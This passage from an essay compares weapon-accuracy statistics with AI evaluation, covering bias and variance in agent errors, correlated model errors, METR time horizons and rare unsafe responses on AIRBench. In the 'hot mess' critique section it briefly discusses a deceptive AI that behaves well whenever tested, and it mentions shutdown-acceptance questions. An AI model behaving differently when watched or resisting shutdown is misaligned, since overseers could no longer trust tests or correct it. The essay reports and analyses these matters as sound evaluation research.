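The conversions used for satellite navigation receivers also assume a circular normal pattern. Van Diggelen's *GPS accuracy*, which predates *GNSS Accuracy*, includes a table of conversion factors that rounds the ratio of the 95% radius to the CEP to 2.1. Factors that involve height also assume that vertical errors are 1.9 times as large as horizontal ones, the average over most of the globe. Under these assumptions, a receiver with a three-dimensional root mean square error of 3 metres has a CEP of about 1.2 metres.

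Van Diggelen tested the factors on two million position fixes, collected over more than 550 hours with corrections from a reference station. The CEP was 42 centimetres, so the factor of 2.1 predicted a 95% radius of about 88 centimetres. The measured radius was 91 centimetres. Van Diggelen warns that the factors may be wrong by about 20% in any one experiment. When the visible satellites are badly placed, the fixes scatter in a long ellipse, and the factor rises from 2.1 towards the 2.9 that applies to errors along a line.

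The assumptions hold less well over short periods. A receiver near a building may pick up signals that have bounced off it, which makes the satellites seem farther away than they are. When a reference station corrects most other errors, these reflections cause most of the remaining error over a few minutes, and they change little in that time. Hundreds of consecutive fixes may therefore share nearly the same error, much as warheads falling on one missile field share the same wind. The fixes then form a tight cluster in the wrong place, and a CEP around their average makes the receiver look more accurate than it is. Over hundreds of hours, the reflections change many times and the errors look random again.

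A receiver's owner can find such a bias by placing the receiver at a point with surveyed coordinates, but missile planners had no equivalent check for the route over the Arctic.

### How much accuracy the target requires

Whether a CEP is an adequate summary depends on the target and on the consequences of a miss. If a miss does harm only beyond some distance, the planner needs the probability of missing by more than that distance. Calculating it usually requires an assumption about the shape of the pattern of impacts as well as a CEP.

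A rough assumption about accuracy is sometimes enough. Bunn and Tsipis note that accuracy is not particularly important in an attack on a city. If a warhead can miss by 3 kilometres and still do what the attacker intended, it matters little whether the CEP is 250 or 400 metres, or whether there is a bias of 300 metres. Against a silo with a lethal radius of 300 metres, either difference could decide whether the attack succeeds.

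Bunn and Tsipis calculated that if the SS-19's CEP were halved, two warheads per silo would destroy more than 80% of the Minuteman force even after some unfavourable variations, because an error of 10 or 20% has little effect on a weapon that is twice as accurate as it needs to be. They therefore expected improvements in guidance to invalidate their reassuring conclusion within a decade or so.

The consequences of a failed attack also depended on how many American missiles survived to retaliate. The 1,000 Minuteman silos held 2,100 warheads. Destroying 72% of the silos would have left about 590 warheads, and destroying 45% would have left about 1,150. An attacker could not repeat the strike to get the average result, so Bunn and Tsipis argued that Soviet planners would have had to consider the worst plausible outcome as well as the expected one. American planners, by contrast, would have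 been hurt most by underestimating Soviet accuracy, so they had reason to assume that it was high.

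## Which parts of the comparison carry over to AI models?

The main terms of a weapon test have counterparts for an AI model, as long as someone can define a correct result. This is easy for programming tasks because they usually come with unit tests, short programs that each check one thing the finished code should do.

| Weapon | AI model | Example from a programming task |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Intended behaviour | All unit tests pass |
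| Bias | Consistent error | One test fails in every run |
| Dispersion | Variation between samples | A test passes in some runs and fails in others |
| Direction of a miss | Kind of failure | Which tests fail |
| Covariance | Failures that occur together | Two tests tend to fail in the same runs |

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures the errors of coding agents by turning each run into a list of ones and zeros, with an entry for each unit test. The target is a list of all ones. Each run's list gives its position, as range and azimuth give the position of an impact, but with an axis for every test. A group of runs therefore has an average position and a scatter around it.

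Covariance also matters for AI models. Suppose two tests each pass in 90% of runs. Both pass in 90% of runs if they always fail together, but in only 81% if they fail independently, even though the average error per test is the same. In the tilted ellipse of impacts, correlation likewise put more shots close to the target.

### Agreement without accuracy

A CEP centred on the average impact point measures how tightly the shots cluster, regardless of where the target is. Testers of language models often measure agreement in a similar way, by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers. This requires no answer key, but a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a perfect score. The consistency score of Rabanser and colleagues also gives full marks to an agent that always fails, so they offer it as a complement to accuracy.

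In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that models from 2024 repeated when asked the same question again. For each question a model got wrong, they drew 15 more answers and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the first. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

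They also tested a detector that treats an answer as suspect when repeated answers differ in meaning. Its score was the chance that it would rate a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. Across four models and two sets of questions, it scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

### Two test suites with 10% error

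Two test suites can have the same error rate with different mixes of bias and variance. Most of the error is variance in a suite where every task fails 10% of the time, but all of it is bias in a suite where one task in ten always fails and the others never do.

If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, the target is 0. A task that fails with probability *p* has an average outcome of *p*, so its squared bias is *p*² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). These add up to *p*, the error rate. Each task in suite A has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09. In suite B, the failing tasks have a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 0, and both are 0 for the other tasks.

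| | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Squared bias | 0.01 (10% of the error) | 0.10 (100%) |
| Variance | 0.09 (90%) | 0 |
| Error rate, majority of 3 runs | 2.8% | 10% |
| Error rate, majority of 5 runs | 0.9% | 10% |

A single run of 100 tasks would show about ten failures in either suite. A second run would distinguish the suites, because all ten failures would recur in suite B but only about one would in suite A.

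The last two rows assume that each task has only two possible answers and that the tester accepts the more common one. In suite A, a vote among three runs goes wrong only if at least two fail, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. In suite B every vote is unanimous, so the same tasks still fail. Voting can remove nearly all of suite A's error, including its small squared bias, because the result depends only on which answer is more common. Hägele and colleagues also describe a definition under which a task has bias only if its most common answer is wrong, and by that definition suite A has no bias.

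Real test suites fall between suites A and B. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests agents on aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, ran 12 models three times on each of 73 tasks. In 31% of the 876 model-task pairs, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Two of the models, qwen3.7-max and gemini-3.5-flash, had a success rate of about 59%. They would have succeeded in all three runs on about 21% of tasks if every task had been equally uncertain, as in suite A, and on 59% if every task had had a fixed result, as in suite B. The actual figures were 50.7% for qwen3.7-max, which is close to suite B, and 42.5% for gemini-3.5-flash, which is about halfway between the two suites.

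The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. It is 0 for suite A and 1 for suite B. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports values from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model, on GAIA, a set of tasks for agents.

In a mixed suite, voting helps on some tasks and hurts on others. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), one model repeatedly judged whether an agent's work met each requirement on a list. For 80% of the requirements, the judge was right more often than not, and a vote among seven judgements was right 99.6% of the time. For the other 20%, a single judgement was right 10.5% of the time and a vote among seven was right 2.4% of the time.

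An average can hide losses on individual problems. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, voting raised the overall accuracy of two small models on 198 hard science problems, from 34% to 37% for one and from 27% to 31% for the other. But it lowered accuracy on 57% of the problems for the first model and on 66% for the second. A few large gains, of up to 70 percentage points, outweighed the many losses.

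### Variance grows with the length of reasoning

Hägele and colleagues, working in a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic, studied which kind of error dominates when language models fail. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, programming problems, and questions such as whether the model would accept being switched off.

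For the multiple-choice questions, their main measure uses the probability that a model assigns to each option. Let *y* be the ideal distribution, which puts all the probability on the correct option, *f* the distribution from one sample, and *f̄* a geometric average over many samples. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*, measures how far one distribution is from another, and

average error = *D*(*y* ‖ *f̄*) + average of *D*(*f̄* ‖ *f*)

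The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. Hägele and colleagues call the variance's share of the total "error-incoherence". This share is 90% in suite A and zero in suite B when measured by squared error instead.

They drew at least 30 samples for almost every question. With fewer samples, variance can be mistaken for bias, because the average of a small group is off target partly by luck. For squared error, the apparent squared bias increases by the variance divided by the number of samples. In suite A, where bias is 10% of the error, it would look like 40% with three runs per task and 13% with 30.

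The clearest finding was that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions the models reasoned about for longer and on programming tasks that took more steps. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question, splitting each question's samples at the median reasoning length. The longer half was about as accurate as the shorter half, but variance made up much more of its error.

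As the two suites would suggest, averaging reduced variance but left bias unchanged. With 320 samples per science question from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged. Agents often can't use this remedy, because an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file can't average that action with others.

The results on model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, variance made up a smaller share of the error on easy questions as models got larger. On the hardest questions its share stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a procedure that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. The paper also includes a survey in which five people ranked humans,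 animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

### Criticism of the "hot mess" paper

The paper concludes that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they are likely to fail inconsistently, without pursuing any stable goal. RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, disputed this in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. RobertM objected that under the paper's definition, a model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias counts as highly incoherent, although it almost never makes a mistake. RobertM also argued that most of the experiments showed no rise in incoherence with model size, and that the abstract emphasised the exceptions.

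One of the paper's authors replied that "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. Another author, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post and revised it, but defended the paper. He argued that incoherence clearly rose with intelligence or size in two of the three main settings. Those two are the survey and the small models trained on a mathematical function, but only the third measures how the errors of working language models change with size, and its results are mixed. The revised post accurately calls the relationship "inconsistent".

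They also disagreed about deceptive AI systems, which would pretend to share their developers' goals. RobertM wrote that the paper assumes such systems away. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a deceptive system would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. This is true of its behaviour as a whole, but a test can measure bias only on the prompts it includes, so a system that behaved well whenever it was tested would have a measured bias of zero.

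*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, also on LessWrong, accepts that longer reasoning goes with more variance but questions the explanation. A long chain of plausible reasoning may justify more of the possible answers than a short one, which would be a property of the questions rather than the models. The comparison within each question does not rule this out. The correlation is still useful to a user deciding whether to ask again, whatever its cause.

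### One model, many users

Suppose 1,000 people ask a model the same question. If the question comes from suite A, about 100 of them will get a wrong answer, and the number will almost always be between 70 and 130. If it is a random question from suite B, there is a 90% chance that nobody gets a wrong answer and a 10% chance that everybody does. The expected number of wrong answers is 100 in both cases, but the outcome is predictable only for suite A. Similarly, Bunn and Tsipis's attacker could predict the result only if the warheads' errors were independent.

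Asking a second copy of the model to check the first would not help in suite B. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same model can all fail on the same input, and that their agreement then makes the result look reliable.

Models from different companies often make correlated errors, which makes them less useful as checks on each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On a second set of questions, most with nine wrong options, pairs drawn from 349 models chose the same wrong option 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate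 models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

Shared errors also limit the accuracy of a vote among different models. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 real models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

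Models' errors can be highly correlated even when their forecasts are independent. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. With that correlation, averaging the three forecasts would reduce the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent. But Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two forecasters guessed independently, with a standard deviation of 0.2, about events that happen half the time, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86. All three models also overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

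Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raise a related objection to the findings of Kim and colleagues. Some questions are harder than others, so models will tend to fail on the same ones even if they have nothing else in common. When Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty, much of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. But their method infers difficulty from the models' own mistakes. When they applied it to OpenAI's models alone, even these looked unrelated, because the method attributed their shared mistakes to hard questions. How much of the overlap comes from similarities between the models is unclear, but whatever its source, it makes a second model less useful for catching the first one's mistakes.

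A second model can still help catch errors that the first one repeats. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had made a self-consistent error. This is much lower than the 87% in the Colombian study, partly because that figure counts only models that were wrong. The choice of models also makes some difference. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) selected groups of five models whose answers to unrelated prompts differed in structure. The majority votes of these groups were wrong on 11.4 of every 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of similar accuracy.

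When many firms use similar models, one person may get the same decision from all of them. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview at all, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Not all of these rejections were errors, since 20 perfect judges would all choose the same quarter and reject the other 75% everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using a single algorithm everywhere makes such exclusion more likely.

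### Where the comparison breaks down

The distance between two craters can be measured directly, but there is no natural distance between two texts. For open-ended questions about safety, Hägele and colleagues used a program that turns each answer into a point, placing answers with similar meanings close together. They could then measure how far the points scattered, but not the bias, because no point stood for the right answer.

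The way distance between answers is measured can also change the conclusion. Tieman and Markou measured how much the answers of 38 models differed in meaning and in structure, judging structure by how well two answers compressed together. Models whose answers differed more in structure shared fewer wrong answers on ten benchmarks. After controlling for structure, Tieman and Markou found no such relationship for meaning.

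An error's severity also can't be measured by how far the output is from the intended one. A command that deletes a test database may differ by one word from a command that deletes all of a company's customer records, while an answer in the wrong format may look nothing like the intended one but be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues therefore score severity separately from frequency, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high. These weights are judgements, so another tester could choose different ones.

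People can disagree about the target for an AI model, such as whether it should refuse a request or how it should answer a question about being switched off, whereas everyone who argued about Soviet missiles agreed that the target was the silo. Developers may also train a model towards the wrong target. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's deviation from its training objective and that objective's deviation from what the developers wanted. A model could meet its training objective perfectly and still have a large bias of the second kind. The researchers believe their own tasks involved little of the second kind, but they expect it to dominate in capable models with poorly chosen objectives.

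Even with an agreed target, the line between bias and dispersion depends on what the tester varies. Suppose a request can be worded in ten ways, and the model always fails with one of them and never with the others. A tester who uses only the failing wording will find pure bias, but one who picks a wording at random each time will find a 10% failure rate that is mostly variance, as in suite A, and can reduce it by voting across different wordings. In most of their multiple-choice tests, Hägele and colleagues changed the worked examples in the prompt as well as the random draws, so the variance they measured includes some effects of the prompt.

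Finally, a model's answers may fall into a few separate groups, so there is no general reason to expect a normal distribution. When asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite options on almost every sample, and the average of the two is an answer it never gave. Hägele and colleagues chose this example because its variance was among the highest in their data. AI models have no fixed multiplier like the one that converts a CEP to a 95% radius, so a tester who wants to know about the worst 5% of answers has to measure them.

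## Where does AI evaluation use a 50% point, and why?

The best-known 50% point in AI testing is the 50% time horizon, which the research nonprofit METR introduced in March 2025. If an agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The agent's speed doesn't affect its time horizon, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

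### How METR calculates a time horizon

The method needs tasks of very different lengths. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used about 170, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out a certain type of file from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and achieving a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026.

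METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks in the larger suite and relied on expert estimates instead.

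Each agent then attempts every task several times, currently six, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve to the agent's results. If *t* is the time a task takes a person, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

This is a logistic curve, which starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is ½, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits both numbers to the agent's results. It also publishes an 80% horizon from the same curve.

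For example, an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a β of 0.86 would have an 80% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 50-hour one.

### The newest figures and their limits

In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon on METR's chart, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". The suite has few long tasks and none over 30 hours, so there is little evidence of where a strong agent's success rate falls to 50%. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI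 research were also getting harder to measure.

There are so few long tasks that a handful can change the result. When METR left out the tasks it had published, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few research tasks on which the model did unusually well. The human times are also uncertain. METR calculated that 80% of the expert estimates are within a factor of four of a task's true length.

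The horizon also depends on the kind of work. One of the original paper's main authors wrote for METR that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where the agent must operate a computer by looking at the screen. The tasks in the suite are tidier than most jobs because they come with complete instructions and a program can check the result.

### What an even chance can mean

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks can come from variation between runs, as in suite A of the previous section, or from a mix of tasks the model always completes and tasks it always fails, as in suite B.

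METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* breaks down the results of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success had been 50% on every task, six attempts would all have ended the same way on only about 3% of tasks.

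Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across 26 AI models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result. They would have expected about 60% if a task's length alone set the chance of success and the attempts were independent.

The GPT-5 agent therefore has roughly a 50% chance of succeeding at a new two-hour task. If a user gives it the same task every week, though, its success rate on that task is probably not close to 50%. It may succeed nearly every time or fail nearly every time, and the horizon doesn't show which. A few trial runs would often settle this, but they wouldn't show that the agent is reliable enough for work where failures have serious consequences, because an agent that fails one time in ten is still quite likely to succeed six times in a row.

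### Extrapolating to 99%

METR's author writes that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. It is tempting to calculate a horizon for that level of reliability from the published figures. Solving the logistic formula for *t* gives

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>

99% horizon = *h* × (1/99)<sup>1/β</sup>

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. The first formula gives *h*/5 when β is ln 4 / ln 5, or about 0.86. With that value, the second formula gives *h*/207, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would have a 99% horizon of 2.9 minutes.

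Those three minutes depend more on the logistic curve than on the agent, just as a 95% radius converted from a CEP depends on the assumed shape of the error distribution. The table compares curves of different shapes that all pass through the same two points, with 50% success at 10 hours and 80% at two hours.

| Assumed curve | 99% horizon |
|---|---|
| Normal | 7.0 minutes |
| Logistic | 2.9 minutes |
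| Weibull | 1.5 minutes |
| Cauchy | 2.5 trillionths of a second |
| Logistic, but 2% of attempts fail at any task length | None |

The Weibull curve comes from the study of how long things survive before they fail, and the Cauchy curve approaches 100% extremely slowly. METR fitted both to Opus 4.6's results, along with several other curves, including a logistic one in which 0.5% of attempts fail even on the shortest tasks. Across these fits, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about two. The 99% horizons in the table differ far more, even though its curves agree exactly at 50% and 80%.

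The last row resembles the weapon whose CEP barely changed when 2% of its shots landed kilometres away. If 2% of attempts failed for reasons unrelated to task length, the original logistic agent's 50% horizon would shrink by 5% and its 80% horizon by 12%. It would have no 99% horizon, because its success rate could not reach 99% on even the shortest task.

### Why the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement

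The published 80% horizon also depends on the curve. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so its top can't be fitted separately from its bottom, and results on long tasks affect the predictions for short ones. METR's author gives the example of an agent that improves on tasks where it used to succeed 20% of the time. Its 80% horizon can fall because the extra successes on long tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve predicts more failures on short tasks.

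Failures on very short tasks can also change the 50% horizon. METR edited the results of Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This could only improve its record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. A logistic curve assigns a very low probability to failures on very short tasks, so the few that had occurred had made the whole fitted curve flatter. By the formula above, removing them would raise the 99% horizon from about 20 seconds to about four minutes.

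Testers with enough tasks could avoid this problem by fitting a more flexible curve, as METR's author recommends. Otherwise, they can directly check the agent's actual success rate on tasks near its supposed 80% horizon.

### The case for 50%

The 50% point is usually the easiest to estimate because a logistic curve plotted against the logarithm of task length is steepest there, so a small error in the success rate causes only a small error in the horizon. If the 10-hour agent's true success rate were one percentage point higher or lower than the curve indicates, its 50% horizon would change by about 5% and its 80% horizon by about 7%. Its 99% horizon would rise from 2.9 to 6.5 minutes if the true rate were higher, but if it were lower, the agent would not reach 99% at any task length.

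METR says it doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. Very short tasks are harder to design, and reliable human times for them are harder to get. The result would also be more sensitive to the choice of method and to broken tasks.

By one estimate, measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. That agrees with the rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb that 300 trials without a failure make a failure rate above 1% unlikely. If each band spanned a factor of four, covering task lengths from one second to 30 hours would take about 2,500 tasks, roughly 11 times as many as METR has. The tasks must be diverse because a narrow set might leave out the kind that the agent fails at in actual use.

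Measuring a 99% horizon would also require well under 1% of tasks to have faulty instructions or scoring. If such faults made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would score 98%. Every model's estimated 99% horizon would then be zero, while its 50% horizon would hardly change.

METR's main purpose was to measure how fast AI is improving, and for that the exact level matters less than the trend. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 212 days since 2019. In January, METR (2026) calculated 196 days, whether it used only the old suite or took its estimates for newer models from the larger one. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that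 multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time.

These are good reasons to use 50% for comparing models whose abilities differ widely. But Nguyen and Fithian's results show that the 50% point isn't always easy to estimate. They allowed the relationship between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI models to curve, and found that difficulty rises little between two and 30 minutes. When success hardly depends on task length, a slight change in the success rate moves the horizon a long way. For some models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, their new estimates fell outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. An increase in the 50% horizon from three to 30 minutes is also a much smaller improvement than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold.

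### Does a 99% horizon grow at the same rate?

Finally, METR argues that because the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, the true horizons at higher reliability probably follow a similar trend. In the original data, the doubling time was 212 days at 50% and 213 days at 80%.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. On a logistic curve, β alone determines the ratio between any two horizons. If the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate, β stays constant, so the choice of curve forces the 99% horizon to grow at that rate too. But an agent could get better at long tasks while still failing 2% of the time for an unrelated reason, such as misreading an instruction. Its 50% and 80% horizons could then double together for years without it ever having a 99% horizon.

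The similarity also does not hold for some individual models. The table gives METR's figures for three of them, along with the 99% horizon that the logistic formula implies. The 80% horizon for GPT-5 comes from METR's report, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and the one for Opus 4.6 follows from METR's published adjustments.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Implied 99% horizon |
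|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 | 38 seconds |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 | 29 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | about 1 hour 10 minutes | 10 | 19 seconds |

The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 is 12 times as long as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its 80% horizon is less than five times as long, and its implied 99% horizon is half as long. METR changed its task suite and corrected an error in its fitting method between the first measurement and the last, so the figures are not strictly comparable. It also seems more likely that a few failures on easy tasks flattened the newer model's curve, as METR's experiment suggests, than that the model is less reliable on short tasks. The formula can't establish that 99% horizons are growing as fast as 50% ones, or that they are shrinking. To find out, testers would have to give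 successive models many short, carefully checked tasks and count the failures.

Progress in real work may also differ from progress on METR's tasks, even at 80%. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026 with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, which work out at about 12 and nine minutes. The 26.7-hour estimate comes from converting scores on a different index into time horizons, not from METR's own measurements, and it is well beyond the 16 hours above which METR calls its results unreliable. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, as Naam discusses. If a fifth of them were, no agent could reach 80% at any length. The comparison is still a reason not to assume that agents will be as reliable in real work as on a suite of tidy tasks, but it doesn't show how much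 of the gap is due to the agents.

### Median scores in reinforcement learning

Researchers argued about median-style summaries before time horizons existed. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, and researchers often test new methods on a collection of old Atari video games. They scale the score on each game so that random play counts as 0 and a human player as 1. For years, the usual headline figure was the median across games, because a few games on which programs beat people by enormous margins could dominate the mean.

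In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues criticised the use of median scores across tasks, pointing out that a method can score zero on nearly half of the tasks without changing the median. In a popular benchmark of 26 games, the median is halfway between the 13th and 14th scores, so the 12 lowest scores could all fall to zero without affecting it. The median is also imprecise, because it depends on only one or two games and most researchers could train a program only a few times on each.

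Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean, which pools the runs from all the games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. It varies less from one experiment to the next than the median does, because it uses half of the runs instead of the scores from one or two games. They also recommended confidence intervals and a chart called a performance profile, and released software that produces all three. Many later papers adopted the interquartile mean, although others continued to report medians and means.

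The interquartile mean made comparisons between methods more precise, but it still excludes the worst results. On the 26-game benchmark, a method's scores on its six worst games could all fall to zero without changing the interquartile mean, if those runs were already in the lowest quarter. The performance profile would show the drop because it plots the share of runs that score above each level.

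## How do rare failures escape a typical-case summary?

Suppose an AI model fails 1% of the time. A tester runs it five times and reports the median result, which is a failure only if at least three of the five runs fail. That happens in about one in 100,000 such tests, so the tester will almost certainly report a success. If people then use the model a million times, it will fail about 10,000 times.

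The median overlooks these failures for the same reason that a few wild shots barely change a CEP. Testers who want to find them often ask instead whether a prompt produces any failure at all in *k* responses. For independent responses and a prompt-level failure probability of *p*, the chance is

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

| Failure rate | Median of 5 runs is a failure | Any failure in 5 | Any failure in 100 | Any failure in 10,000 | Failures expected in a million uses |
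|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 117 | 41% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 4.9% | 63% | over 99.9% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100 million | 0.5% | 9.5% | over 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 100 billion | 0.05% | 1.0% | 63% | 100 |

The last column is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) uses the same multiplication and lists independence among its assumptions, but the expected number of failures requires only that the average failure rate stay the same. Independence affects only how predictable the total is, as it did for the warheads that might share a bias.

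The other columns do assume that responses are independent. This is a reasonable approximation for one prompt under fixed settings, because the software makes new random draws for each response, although Broadwater notes that conditions on a shared server could still link them. Putting an average over many prompts into the formula is a worse mistake, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. If every prompt fails 1% of the time, 100 responses to one prompt have a 63% chance of including a failure. If one prompt in 100 always fails and the others never do, the average is still 1%, but 100 responses to a randomly chosen prompt have only a 1% chance of including one.

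### Five responses compared with 150

Real models fall between these extremes. Broadwater and Broadwater tested two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, on the 5,694 prompts of AIRBench, a benchmark of requests in risk categories taken from regulations and company policies. They collected five responses to each prompt, then a separate set of 150. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, labelled a response a failure if it was harmful or did not properly refuse a harmful task.

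| | Qwen, 5 responses | Qwen, 150 responses | Gemma, 5 responses | Gemma, 150 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses | 7.50% | 7.54% | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with any failure | 771 (14%) | 1,554 (27%) | 84 (1.5%) | 290 (5.1%) |
| Failures on the median prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The median prompt showed no failures in either the five-response set or the larger one, because most prompts never failed. The mean was already accurate with five responses per prompt (28,470 per model), but it did not show which prompts were at risk of failing. Qwen passed all five times on 4,923 prompts, but 790 of these produced at least one failure in the larger set. Gemma passed all five times on 5,610 prompts, of which 214 later produced a failure.

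If Qwen had failed 7.5% of the time on every prompt, five responses per prompt would have revealed failures on about 1,840 prompts, and 150 would have revealed failures on practically all of them. Instead, the failures were concentrated in 1,554 prompts, on which Qwen's average failure rate was about 28%. A user who often sends such requests therefore runs nearly four times the average risk.

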